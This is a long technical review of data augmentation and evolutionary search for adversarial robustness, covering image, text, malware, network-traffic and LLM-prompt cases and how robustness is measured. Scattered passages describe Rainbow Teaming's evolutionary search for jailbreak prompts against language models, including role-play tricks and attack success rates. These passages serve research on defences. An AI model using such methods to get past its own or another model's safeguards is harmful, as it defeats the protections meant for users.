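*Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues, 2024) tested whether mixing makes networks more robust. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without adversarial training, varying the share of altered images from 10% to 100%. They then attacked the networks with 100 steps of PGD, limiting the change either to 1/255 per pixel value or to a total (Euclidean) size of 0.1. The table compares the results with training on unaltered images. Ordinary augmentation means random crops,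 flips, rotations and colour changes.

| Method | Robustness when used alone | Robustness with ordinary augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | large rise | |
| Mixup | large fall | small rise |
| Manifold mixup (blends the network's internal representations) | large fall | small rise |
| CutMix | large fall | small rise |
| Cutout (blanks out a square) | small fall | large rise |
| Images from a generative model (CIFAR-10 only) | little change | small rise |

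Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the newer methods improve robustness only when combined with ordinary augmentation. But their results suggest that adding mixup or CutMix reduced the benefit of ordinary augmentation, which produced a large rise in robustness by itself. The comparison is not exact, because the combined runs applied ordinary augmentation to only half of the images.

Networks became less robust as Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues mixed a larger share of the images, but with Cutout the share of altered images made little difference. Earlier studies had usually tested each method with a single share, which could hide this effect.

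None of these networks was robust by the usual standard. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, PGD fooled each of them on more than 98% of CIFAR-10 images.

Mixup did little to improve robustness to natural variation either. When Gao and colleagues tested it on rotations, shifts and shears, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 1.69%, compared with 1.40% for standard training and 70.70% for Sensei. On traffic signs and house numbers, mixup did slightly worse than standard training. This comparison is weak evidence about evolution, because blending two upright photographs does not train a network on tilted ones. Mixup had higher clean accuracy than Sensei on four of the five datasets.

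The blended labels may explain why some studies found that mixup helped. *The Power of Many* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the two Wang groups already mentioned) compared training with and without soft labels, which give the correct class a little less than 100% and share the rest among the other classes. Under a one-step gradient attack, soft labels raised the score of a network trained with mixup from 3.91% to 21.14%. The gain was even larger with RandAugment, which changes images randomly but doesn't mix them, where the score rose from 6.37% to 43.48%.

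Part of that gain probably comes from misleading gradients. A network trained with soft labels and random erasing, which is similar to Cutout, scored 41.56% under the one-step attack but only 19.18% under PGD.

Mixing may be more useful during adversarial training. *AugRmixAT* (2022) reports that mixing augmented images during this training improved robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks. *TabularBench* also found good results on tabular data from combining CutMix with adversarial training.

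### Images from generative models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. If the developer asks for a picture of a cat, the request also supplies the label "cat", which is correct only if the model draws a cat.

In the min-max problem, a generative model supplies more starting images *x*, while an evolutionary search looks for a harmful change δ to an existing image. Adversarial training on generated images still uses PGD to find δ. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues did not use adversarial training, which probably explains why generated images did little for robustness in their experiments.

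Researchers had shown by 2021 that generated images could improve adversarial training, and *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) increased the number of generated images to 50 million. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists the 2023 paper's CIFAR-10 results alongside those of adversarial training without generated images. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under AutoAttack with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

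| Generated images | Network | Passes through the data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 400 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | WRN-70-16 | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Some of the improvement comes from longer training and, in the last row, a larger network. But doubling the training time with 1 million images added only 0.6 points, so the extra images probably account for most of the gain from 63.35% to 67.31%. Clean accuracy also rose.

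Huang and colleagues raised the score to 72.03% with 50 million images and a different type of network, which they also trained to imitate the diffusion model's internal representations. The imitation added 0.7 points.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that the best result from adversarial training on generated images is about 74% robust accuracy, using 300 million images, or 6,000 for every real training image. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% as the top score on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. The top-scoring network also uses *MeanSparse* (2024), which removes small variations in a network's internal features after adversarial training, so any gain from this step does not come from the data.

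More images are unlikely to close the remaining gap. *Lipschitz Thinking* describes a forecast that robust accuracy will level off near 90% and that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That would be roughly a billion times as much computation as the 74% network, which took more than 10²¹ operations.

On ImageNet, where the usual perturbation limit is 4/255, Bunzel lists a top robust accuracy of 62.12%. It is unclear how much generated images contributed. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, write that all the top adversarially robust models on RobustBench use generated data. Bunzel lists 29 of the 30 ImageNet models as using no additional data, but may be counting only real images as additional data.

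In ImageNet tests by Huang and colleagues, adding 4 million generated images raised robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34% for one network and from 51.62% to 54.88% for another.

Evolved examples are deliberately hard, whereas Huang and colleagues note that images from diffusion models may be easier to classify than real ones. Easy images can apparently still help a lot if there are enough of them and a gradient attack makes each one harder during training. Realism may not matter much. Siedel and colleagues gave generated images the textures of paintings, which made them less realistic by a standard measure but more useful for training.

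Their networks reached 93.54% average accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with random corruptions, better than the previous best method, so generated images can help with natural variation as well as attacks. But this score is an average over corruptions, whereas Sensei's test counted an image as correct only if the network classified every variant of it correctly.

### Perturbations prepared in advance

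Wang and colleagues' main proposal, the Universal Adversarial Augmenter (UAA), is designed to avoid the computation needed for searching during training. A second neural network, the generator, produces a perturbation for any image in one step. The perturbation is limited to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under 8/255.

The generator trains for ten epochs to raise the loss of a classifier. The program gives the classifier new random weights at the start of each epoch and keeps them fixed until the next, so that the generator doesn't learn to exploit one classifier's weaknesses. This means the generator trains against classifiers that have learned nothing about images, so it is surprising that its perturbations help at all. After this stage, the generator stays fixed and alters the images used to train the real classifier.

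The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean accuracy | One-step attack | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 78.54% | 48.95% | 68.00% | 10 h 43 min |
| UAA, random erasing and AugMix | 92.29% | 54.62% | 48.83% | 6 h 59 min |
| UAA and RandAugment | 91.36% | 46.93% | 33.61% | 2 h 2 min |

AugMix blends several altered versions of the same image. Random erasing and AugMix together, without UAA, scored 33.58% under PGD, so UAA accounts for about 15 points of the score in the second row. UAA alone scored 25.06%.

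The attack results are hard to trust. PGD should be stronger than a one-step attack with the same limit, yet the adversarially trained network did 19 points better under PGD. On CIFAR-100, UAA also scored higher under PGD (30.46%) than under the one-step attack (19.50%). Either the two attacks had different limits or PGD was badly tuned. Wang and colleagues did not use AutoAttack or an attack designed for UAA, so the table is much stronger evidence for the saving in time than for robustness.

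UAA's generator does not adapt as the classifier learns, so UAA may also share the problem of the fixed adversarial examples in the text experiments. An evolutionary search against the current classifier would avoid this, but Wang and colleagues did not compare UAA with one.

### Random alterations in a robustness competition

Random changes without selection were enough to win a 2025 competition at ECML-PKDD, a European machine-learning conference. Entrants had to tell two kinds of particle jets apart using tabular data with 87 numerical features. The organisers' attack replaces some of a record's values with values drawn at random from the same columns, and uses a model's predictions to find the changes that fool it.

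Stefanopoulos and Voskou (2025), in *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution*, made their training data in the same way but without querying a model. For each record, they made 50 variants with 5 values replaced and 50 with 10 replaced, all with the original label, which gave them 15 million altered records. This method is mutation without selection, and it needs almost no computation per record.

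Their entry, which averaged the predictions of four networks, had an accuracy of 0.88 on clean records and about 0.72 on attacked ones. The final score was the average of the two, 0.80, which was 0.02 ahead of second place.

The competition favoured random data because the attack replaced values at random and the entrants knew how it worked. Stefanopoulos and Voskou also designed a new network and reported no results without the altered records, so it is unclear how much the data contributed. They did not check whether replacing ten values could change a record's true class. A genetic algorithm might have found harder records, but it would have had to query a model millions of times to produce as many.

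Generative models are another way to make synthetic network traffic without evolution. *Diff-DDoS* (2026) trains an attack detector on records from a diffusion model, but found that adversarial training with PGD, which does not require training a generator first, was competitive.

### Genetic and greedy searches over augmentations

Evolution can also choose which augmentations to use, but a simpler search appears to have done better at this. In *Composite Data Augmentations for Synthetic Image Detection against Real-World Perturbations*, Amarantidou, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) trained detectors to recognise AI-made images after compression, blurring and added noise. These changes happen in ordinary online use and are not attacks aimed at the detector.

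The greedy search trained one detector with each augmentation, kept the best augmentation, and then tried adding each of the others. The genetic search represented each candidate as a list of ones and zeros showing which augmentations to use. It had a population of five, ran for eight generations, and used crossover and mutation.

| Search | Best combination | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
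| Genetic, first generation | compression, noise, sharpening, contrast | 71.42% |
| Genetic, by the sixth generation | not reported | 71.53% |
| Greedy | compression, blur, colour inversion | 78.31% |

Mean average precision measures how well a detector ranks AI-made images above real ones, averaged over the test datasets. Evolution raised this score by only 0.11 points over the best of the first combinations.

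Amarantidou and colleagues caution that limited time and computation may have kept the genetic algorithm from performing as well as it could. Five candidates over eight generations cover about 40 combinations of augmentations, while even ten augmentations allow 1,024. They also trained the detectors in the genetic search on only four of the 20 image categories, which could lower the scores under any search method. The result is therefore good evidence that greedy search is a practical choice, but not that it would outperform the genetic algorithm with equal data and computation.

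An industrial case study from 2020, *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, found that genetic augmentation made a classifier of user-interface images more robust than two random methods did. But the developers interviewed for the study wanted augmentation that would not slow training, which favours the random methods.

### Where evolution has a rival

For small pixel changes, adversarial training with PGD and generated images is the strongest tested alternative. No evolved-image method described here has shown comparable robustness at 8/255. Generating millions of images takes a lot of compute, but a developer without it can still use PGD with several random starts.

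For rotations and lighting changes, random augmentation takes less computation than Sensei but improves robustness less, while worst-of-10 comes closer to Sensei's results and is simpler to program. For text, there is no good evidence that evolution works better than random substitution, best-first search or certified training.

The case for evolution is strongest when valid inputs are hard to construct, as with botnet records and Windows malware. For malicious PDFs, though, the search over feature values was a strong alternative and took less compute. Even for botnets and Windows malware, the evidence lacks a comparison with a simple baseline of random changes that keep the record valid or the program working, without any selection for high loss.

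## Perturbation limits, correct labels and diversity across the cases

Anyone who evolves training examples must decide how far an example may change, what makes its label correct and how to keep the candidates from becoming near-copies of one another. The table compares these choices in seven cases. The network traffic row describes MoEvA2 rather than GAOR, Thompson and Suomalainen's algorithm, because GAOR seems to have evolved a choice of columns rather than the records themselves.

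| Case | What evolves | What limits the change | What makes the label correct | What keeps variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Sensei) | A list of settings, such as rotation and shift | A range for each setting | The ranges are narrow | A separate population for every image |
| Pixel changes (ER-APT) | A change to every pixel value | 1/255 per pixel value | The change is too small to see | Nine random starts, then slight noise |
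| Film reviews (genetic word substitution) | A text with some words replaced | Near-synonyms only, and at most 20% of the words | The new words mean nearly the same; people checked 100 texts | 60 candidates, with random choice of parents and words |
| Android malware | A working app | The app must stay malicious | A check that it is still malicious | An archive with a place for each level of similarity to the original |
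| Source code (ALERT) | A list of new variable names | 30 possible names for each variable | Renaming doesn't affect what a program does | Random changes to the lists |
| Network records (MoEvA2) | The values in a record | A distance limit and validity rules | The attacker's fixed fields stay the same | Random changes, and three goals scored separately |
| Prompts (Rainbow Teaming) | The wording of a prompt | A risk category and a style, but no limit on rewording | A judge model, and refusals written by a larger model | An archive of 100 cells |

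For photographs, pixel changes, reviews and network records, the program copies the original label without checking each new example. ALERT also copies the original label, but the label stays correct however many variables ALERT renames, so the size of a change does not reliably predict the risk of a wrong label.

### When crossover stays within the limit

Two parents within a perturbation limit can produce a child that exceeds it, depending on the type of limit and how the parents are combined.

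| Limit on | Child that averages its parents | Child that swaps their features |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature's change | Always within the limit | Always within the limit |
| Total size of the change | Always within the limit | Up to 1.41 times the limit |
| Number of changed features | Up to twice the limit | Up to twice the limit |

Averaging is safe for any convex limit, which means that the straight line between two allowed changes contains only allowed changes. The limits in the first two rows are convex. If perturbations *a* and *b* each have size at most ε, then for any weight λ between 0 and 1

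$$\lVert \lambda a+(1-\lambda)b\rVert \;\le\; \lambda\lVert a\rVert+(1-\lambda)\lVert b\rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

Swapping features keeps the child within a limit that applies to each feature separately, because every value in the child comes from a parent within that limit. It can break a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. For example, (ε, 0) and (0, ε) both have length ε, but a child that takes the changed feature from each is (ε, ε), with length √2 ε (about 1.41ε). This is the largest length a swap can produce, because the child's squared length is at most the sum of its parents' squared lengths, which is at most 2ε².

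An excess this large occurs only when the parents change different features. If both parents change every pixel by random amounts, the child's perturbation gets about half its squared length from each, so its length stays close to ε. For a CIFAR-10 photograph, which has 3,072 colour values, the length would typically differ from ε by about 1%.

Limits on the number of changed features are common for text, and they are not convex. *SAFER* (2020) certifies text classifiers against an attacker who can replace at most *R* words, each with a synonym from a fixed list. Swapping words between two altered versions of a text respects the synonym lists but can exceed the limit, because two parents that each change *k* words can produce a child that changes 2*k*.

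Children often break the limit, though the most extreme cases are rare. The genetic attack on film reviews used at most 100 words of each review, so its 20% cap allowed up to 20 changes. Suppose two parents have each changed 20 words, with no word in common, and the child takes each word from either parent with equal probability. The child has 20 changes on average and a 44% chance of having more. Its chance of inheriting all 40 is less than one in a trillion.

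Some perturbation limits depend on combinations of features. The genetic attack used a language model to check each new word against the current text, so one substitution can allow or rule out another, as Jia and colleagues point out in their work on certified training. Crossover can then produce a child containing a pair of words that the search never checked together. It can similarly break the validity rules for network records, as the packet example showed.

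Crossover of finished images is also riskier than crossover of transformation settings. *IGAff* (Echim, Preda and colleagues, 2025) describes the Affine Genetic Attack (AGA), which rotates, shifts, scales and shears pictures and adds noise. Its crossover swaps the top rows of two altered pictures. If one picture leans left and the other leans right, the child has a visible break across the middle, which no rotation or shear of the original could produce. Sensei swaps the settings, so its children are always ordinary transformed photographs.

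### Projection, repair, rejection and restarting

When the limit is on total length, projection shrinks the child's whole perturbation from (ε, ε) to (0.71ε, 0.71ε). Crossover can still help after this projection. If both features affect the classifier's score equally, each parent lowers the score by ε and the shrunken child lowers it by 1.41ε.

Word substitutions can't be scaled down, so text that exceeds the cap needs repair instead. A program could undo substitutions until the text is under the cap, starting with those that raise the loss least. Finding these takes an extra query to the classifier for each substitution. Repair also works for a network record with a wrong average packet size, which the program can recalculate from the other fields.

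Rejection is simpler, since the program just discards an invalid child and makes another. Sensei does this when a setting is outside its range. Rejection wastes little work when invalid children are rare, but in the example with 20 changed words it would discard 44% of all children. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* instead counts the whole attempt as a failure if the text exceeds its cap on changed words.

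Sensei restarts from the original, which prevents small changes from adding up over the generations. AGA instead mutates the previous winner, and each mutation can rotate it by up to 3 degrees and add between 0 and 0.1 to every pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Over seven rounds, the rotation could reach 21 degrees and the added brightness 0.7. AGA's only limit on pixels is that they stay between 0 and 1. Echim and colleagues also describe a simpler attack without evolution. It tries seven random transformations but applies each to the original picture, so it never rotates the picture by more than 3 degrees.

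Accumulation is worse for words, because chains of near-synonyms connect "good" to "bad". About three-quarters of the words for which Jia and colleagues found any near-synonyms belonged to the same linked group as "good" and "bad". Restarting removes this problem, but a child can still inherit too many changes at once.

### When the highest loss comes from a wrong label

A variant can have high loss because its true label has changed or because the classifier gets it wrong. A search for high loss can select either kind, and a stronger search selects mislabeled variants more often. Suppose a share *q* of all variants have a changed label, and these always have a higher loss than the others. The variant with the highest loss among *k* random variants is then mislabeled with probability $1-(1-q)^k$.

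| Variants tried | *q* = 0.1% | *q* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | almost 100% |

These figures are a worst case, because an inaccurate classifier also gives high losses to many correctly labelled variants. But the assumption becomes more realistic as the classifier improves, because a larger share of its remaining high losses comes from wrong labels. Evolution could also reach mislabelled variants faster than random sampling, since it breeds from the candidates with the highest loss.

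Two earlier results fit this pattern. People disagreed with the original answers to Ivgi and Berant's BoolQ questions more often when the changes came from a search for high loss than when they were random. Many of the bin-packing lists that Hart and colleagues evolved had a new correct answer.

Mislabeled examples do more damage when a search chooses them than when they occur at random. Suppose a network has to tell 6s from 9s, and a 9 looks exactly like an upside-down 6. If random augmentation turns 10% of the digits upside down and keeps their labels, 90% of the images that look like a 6 still have the label "6". The network does best by answering "6" with 90% confidence, and it still classifies every upright digit correctly.

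Now suppose that a search picks whichever way up has the higher loss. Let *a* be the probability of "6" that the network gives to an image that looks like a 6, and *b* the probability of "6" that it gives to one that looks like a 9. The worst-case loss on one digit of each kind is

$$-\ln\min(a,b)\;-\;\ln\big(1-\max(a,b)\big)$$

This is lowest when *a* and *b* are both one half, so the network that does best at this task can't tell 6s from 9s at all. Sensei's limit of 30 degrees rules out this case, but the same thing can happen on a smaller scale wherever the perturbation limit lets one class overlap another.

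The best evidence that wrong labels do damage comes from Tong and colleagues' work on malicious PDFs. Training reduced accuracy on ordinary files less when the conserved features were held fixed. Fixing those features changed the search as well as the labels, so wrong labels may not explain all of the difference.

Certified training on film reviews similarly reduced accuracy on unaltered text. One of Jia and colleagues' certified networks classified only 86% of its unaltered training reviews correctly, while an ordinary network got 89% on reviews it had never seen. Making the certified networks deeper or wider did not help. They suggest that the large set of allowed substitutions adds a lot of noise. During training, they also allowed substitutions that their language model would have ruled out in the tests, so some of this noise could come from reviews whose meaning had changed. The training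 method's imprecise bounds on the loss could have the same effect.

A few wrong labels, as in the failed retraining experiment on film reviews, probably do little harm. The danger is greater when the search replaces every example with its hardest variant throughout training.

The safest remedy is to recompute the label, as Hart and colleagues did. Where this is impossible, a developer can tighten the perturbation limit or, as with Q-DIG's robot instructions, stop rewarding examples that always fail.

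### How quickly a population loses variety

Averaging parents makes a population less varied. Suppose the values in two independent parents have variance σ², and the program draws the weight λ uniformly between 0 and 1. The variance of the child is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2\big]\,\sigma^2=\Big(\tfrac13+\tfrac13\Big)\sigma^2=\tfrac23\,\sigma^2$$

If every new generation consisted only of such averages, about 13% of the variance would remain after five generations. Swapping features instead keeps the variance of each feature the same on average, because each value in the child is copied from one parent.

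Averaging parents in ER-APT halves the variance, whereas averaging independent parents would cut it to two-thirds. This is because ER-APT picks two different parents from only three survivors, so an extreme survivor always mixes with a less extreme one.

Mutation can restore variety, but ER-APT's mutation is weak. Its noise lies between −0.1ε and 0.1ε, while the initial perturbations range from −ε to ε, so the noise has 1% of their variance. The new population is one-third survivors, one-third mutants and one-third averages. The noise replaces the variance lost to averaging only once the survivors' variance has fallen to about 2% of the initial variance. This calculation leaves out the gradient steps, which can push candidates apart or make them almost identical.

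Selection narrows the population further. If the loss rises steadily in one direction and the candidates follow a bell curve along it, the top third has only 28% of the original variance in that direction, and averaging independent parents from this third reduces it to 19%. With thousands of pixels, most directions barely affect the loss, so selection leaves the variety in them almost untouched, but that variety is less useful for training because it hardly affects the model's answers.

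The strength of selection differs a lot between methods. In the earlier example of the genetic attack on text, selection among the three candidates was weak, about as varied as choosing evenly among 2.9 parents. At the other extreme, AGA fills the whole population with copies of the best candidate after every round.

This leaves AGA's crossover with almost nothing to combine. The population has three members, and only the first two can exchange rows. With Echim and colleagues' settings, each member has a 30% chance of mutating, and the pair has a 30% chance of crossover. Exchanging rows between identical copies changes nothing, so crossover has an effect in only about 15% of rounds, or about once in a seven-round run.

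Archives preserve variety more directly, because a new prompt in Rainbow Teaming is compared only with the prompt in its own cell. Scoring several goals separately is less effective because, as Dong and colleagues note, candidates with different trade-offs between goals do not necessarily behave differently. Two of MoEvA2's records could be at different distances from the original and still exploit the same weakness. An archive has a similar problem if its categories don't match the model's weaknesses, since prompts about fraud and self-harm might both succeed through the same role-play trick.

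### Testing ER-APT's theorem

Jia and colleagues, the group behind ER-APT, support their argument for diversity with a theorem. It assumes that the loss can't change too quickly, so that for some constant *K* the losses at two perturbations differ by at most *K* times the distance between them. Suppose that the average loss over the population $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N$ is at most γ, and that every allowed perturbation δ is within a distance η of some member. The theorem then states that

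$$L(\delta)\le\gamma+K\eta$$

Jia and colleagues argue that mutation and crossover make the population diverse, which keeps η small and the bound tight.

The theorem is false as stated, because a low average does not make every member's loss low. Suppose eight of nine perturbations have a loss of 0 and the ninth has a loss of 9γ, so the average is γ. At the ninth perturbation, the distance to the nearest member is 0, so the theorem's bound on the loss there is γ, but the loss is 9γ.

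Either of two simple changes corrects it. The first replaces γ with the highest loss in the population. The second keeps the average loss but replaces η with the average distance from δ to all the members, which removes the argument for diversity. For any population, some allowed perturbation has an average distance of at least ε from the members, while the unaltered image is within ε of every allowed perturbation. Spreading the population out therefore can't reduce the worst-case distance below that of the unaltered image alone.

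Even with the first correction, nine perturbations are far too few to make η small. Under a per-pixel limit, the distance between two perturbations is their largest difference at any pixel value. Another allowed perturbation can therefore be at least ε away from all nine. For each of the nine, it changes a different pixel value by the full ε, with the opposite sign to the existing perturbation's change at that value.

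The table shows this for three perturbations at three pixels, with values in units of ε. The sign at pixel 1 is opposite to A's, the sign at pixel 2 is opposite to B's, and the sign at pixel 3 is opposite to C's.

| Perturbation | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Distance from the new point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| B | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.7 | −1.0 | 2.0 |
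| Unaltered image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| New point | −1 | −1 | 1 | |

In the worst case, then, ER-APT's nine perturbations cover the allowed region no better than the unaltered image alone. Getting η below ε would take a separate perturbation for every combination of +ε and −ε across the pixel values, which is more than a million perturbations for just 20 values. Limits on a perturbation's total length have a similar problem whenever there are fewer perturbations than pixel values.

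Jia and colleagues also write that standard adversarial training guarantees robustness only at isolated worst-case points. But if training made the highest loss in the region small, the loss would be small everywhere in the region. They call their bound stronger when γ + *K*η is less than the highest loss. If the theorem were true, this could never happen for any one set of prompts, because no loss would exceed γ + *K*η.

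ER-APT's measured gain over FAP may still be real, because the calculation concerns the worst case over every pixel and a real network may be sensitive to only a few directions. If only two directions mattered, nine perturbations in a three-by-three grid would put every point within ε/3 of a perturbation. But ER-APT selects for high loss, which could cluster its perturbations instead of spreading them out. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that diversity caused the gain.

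### The worst variant or varied ones

Hard examples and varied examples can improve training for different reasons, and an evolutionary search usually changes both difficulty and variety. Sensei's experiments come closest to separating the two effects. Worst-of-10 differs from random augmentation only in choosing harder variants, and it gave higher robust accuracy on all 15 networks, so harder examples help when their labels remain correct.

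In the test with three transformations, picking the worst of ten variants added more than evolution did afterwards on 13 of the 15 networks. Evolution did make the training images even harder. Gao and colleagues found that training loss started at similar levels with Sensei and worst-of-10, but Sensei soon produced variants with higher loss.

Hardness doesn't seem to explain all of Sensei's advantage, however, since Sensei worked almost as well when its fitness function was neuron coverage instead of loss. Coverage is a crude measure of how unusual an image is, so searching for unusual variants may be nearly as useful as searching for those with the highest loss, at least when every variant stays within the same narrow ranges.

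For text, whether random or hard examples work better depends on whether the examples stay fixed during training. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, eight fixed random variants of each film review worked better than one fixed hard variant, though having more examples may be part of the reason. When fresh examples were generated during training, the harder ones did slightly better.

Fresh examples also did better than fixed ones among the methods that Jia and colleagues compared with ER-APT. APT, which makes new adversarial images as its prompts change, had an average robust accuracy of 6.42%, compared with 2.04% for AdvPT, which makes them all in advance with untuned CLIP. Both accuracies are so low that the comparison is weak evidence, but it agrees with the text results.

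Random word substitution adds variety without searching for hard cases, and on long texts this has clear limits: it protected Jia and colleagues' networks much less than certified training did. After certified training, the genetic attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed, because the training had almost eliminated errors that required many changes at once.

DALE, a training method in Robey's thesis, searches for examples that are both hard and varied. It replaces PGD's steps with Langevin steps, which follow the gradient but add random noise. The noise makes it sample high-loss perturbations from a wider area instead of heading for a single peak. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, Robey reports higher clean and robust accuracy than earlier methods achieved with the same type of network. DALE also adjusts the balance between clean and adversarial loss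 during training, so the noise may not explain all of the improvement.

Another chapter of the thesis proposes probabilistically robust learning, a compromise between average and worst-case performance. A simple version for evolved examples would skip the few variants with the highest loss and train on the next hardest. This would also remove some mislabeled examples, but the model would not be trained on its rarest real weaknesses.

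A direct test of diversity would train on several perturbations of each image, keeping their average loss fixed and varying only the distance between them. For ER-APT, this could mean comparing its three survivors with three equally hard perturbations chosen to be far apart. If the perturbations chosen to be far apart gave no better robustness, diversity would be unlikely to explain ER-APT's results, and the extra gradient computation would be a more likely explanation.

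## How robustness gains are measured and what distorts them

A model can score better on a robustness test because it has become harder to fool, or because the test resembles what it was trained on. Studies of evolved examples often leave both explanations open. To choose between them, a reader needs to know which attack the researchers used, how they counted successful attacks and what they changed besides the training data.

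### Four levels of test

The easiest robustness test uses the generator that made the training examples. A harder test uses other fixed attacks that played no part in training but weren't designed against this defence. An adaptive attack is harder still, because its designer studies the defence to find a way around it. Certification replaces the attack with a proof that no allowed change to the input alters the prediction.

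Tests that use the same generator as training also vary in difficulty. Some studies reuse examples generated before the model was retrained, while others run a new search against the retrained model. After a model was fine-tuned on Rainbow Teaming's prompts, held-out prompts succeeded against it 0.3% of the time, while prompts from a new search succeeded 39% of the time.

| Case | Test with the training generator | Test with another attack |
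|---|---|---|
| Photographs (Sensei) | The same transformations and ranges | None |
| Pixel changes (ER-APT) | PGD with 100 steps, a longer version of the gradient steps in training | AutoAttack, with doubtful figures |
| Film reviews (genetic word substitution) | A new search against the retrained network | None |
| Android malware | New variants, but not evolved against the retrained detector | None |
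| Source code (ALERT) | Old examples made against the original model | Old examples from MHM |
| Network records (MoEvA2) | A new search against the retrained model | A gradient attack, on loan data |
| Prompts (Rainbow Teaming) | Held-out prompts and a new search | PAIR |

GAOR, the other algorithm for network traffic, had only a test with ZooAttack, probably on five records.

None of these cases includes an adaptive attack or a certificate. A new search adapts to the retrained model's weights, but it makes the same kinds of change by the same method. An attacker who knew that a classifier was trained on a genetic search's output might use the same synonyms but start with the words that the search rarely changes.

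Researchers still use a 2019 checklist for robustness tests. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists three of its recommendations: using adaptive attacks, varying the types of attack, and checking that each attack has run long enough to stop improving.

Averages over several attacks can hide poor worst-case robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) describes a benchmark that tested 16 models with nine attacks at 20 strengths. The models' worst-case robustness was below random guessing, even when the average improved.

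### Why attacks overstate robustness and certificates understate it

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which the model classifies every allowed variant correctly. An attack that fails on an input shows only that this attack found no error there. A certificate that fails shows only that the proof didn't work. Therefore

$$\text{certified accuracy}\;\le\;\text{true robust accuracy}\;\le\;\text{accuracy under attack}$$

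Jia and colleagues, who worked on certified training for text, measured both ends of this range. Their method, interval bound propagation, finds a range for every number the network computes. It starts with the lowest and highest values that the allowed words can produce and carries these ranges through each layer. If the right class still scores highest in the worst case within the final ranges, no allowed substitution can change the answer.

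The ranges can be too wide because the method ignores how the numbers depend on each other. Suppose a network computes *u* − *u* + 1, where *u* lies between −1 and 1, and answers "positive" when the result is above 0. The result is always 1, so the answer never changes. But the method treats the two copies of *u* as independent and gives a range from −1 to 3, so it can't certify the answer.

These are the results for one type of network, a convolutional network, on 1,000 IMDB reviews:

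| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under the genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Random substitution | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Certified | 74.2% | 75.0% |

For the network trained on random substitutions, true robust accuracy on these reviews could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%. The attack may have missed many errors, or the ranges may have been too wide. Certified training is still clearly better, because its lower bound of 74.2% is above that upper bound, so no stronger attack within the same rules could reverse the ranking.

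Two attack results can't establish which model is more robust, because each is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a better attack might lower one much more than the other. This applies to every comparison in the seven cases between evolved examples and another kind of training data.

Certificates are also much faster to compute. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours. But a certificate covers only the changes it specifies, so this one doesn't cover inserted sentences.

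A small evolutionary search can be a weak test of robustness. The genetic attack used 60 candidates for 40 generations, or about 2,400 texts per review, while the median review has about 10³¹ allowed versions. If one version in 10,000 fooled the classifier, 2,400 random draws would miss every such version 79% of the time. Evolution should do better than random draws when small improvements lead towards an error. Training the classifier on the output of the same search could remove those improvements without removing the error.

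Against the network with certified training, the genetic attack missed errors on at most 8 of the 1,000 reviews, but it may have missed far more on the other networks. The size of a search is therefore not enough to tell how many errors it misses.

### How AutoAttack works

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers can't weaken the test by choosing poor ones:

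1. Auto-PGD follows the gradient of cross-entropy, the usual training loss, for 100 steps and adjusts its own step size.
2. A second version of Auto-PGD uses a different loss and aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that causes an error, also with nine target classes.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

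Square Attack is in effect mutation and selection with a population of one. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail when a network is very confident. Suppose that a network gives three classes the scores 10, 4 and 2, and the first class is correct. The wrong classes together get a probability of 0.28%, which leaves a small but usable gradient. Multiplying all three scores by 20 changes no prediction, but it makes that probability so small that single-precision arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero. The basic form of the other loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), avoids this:

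$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is −0.75 both before the multiplication (−6/8) and after it (−120/160).

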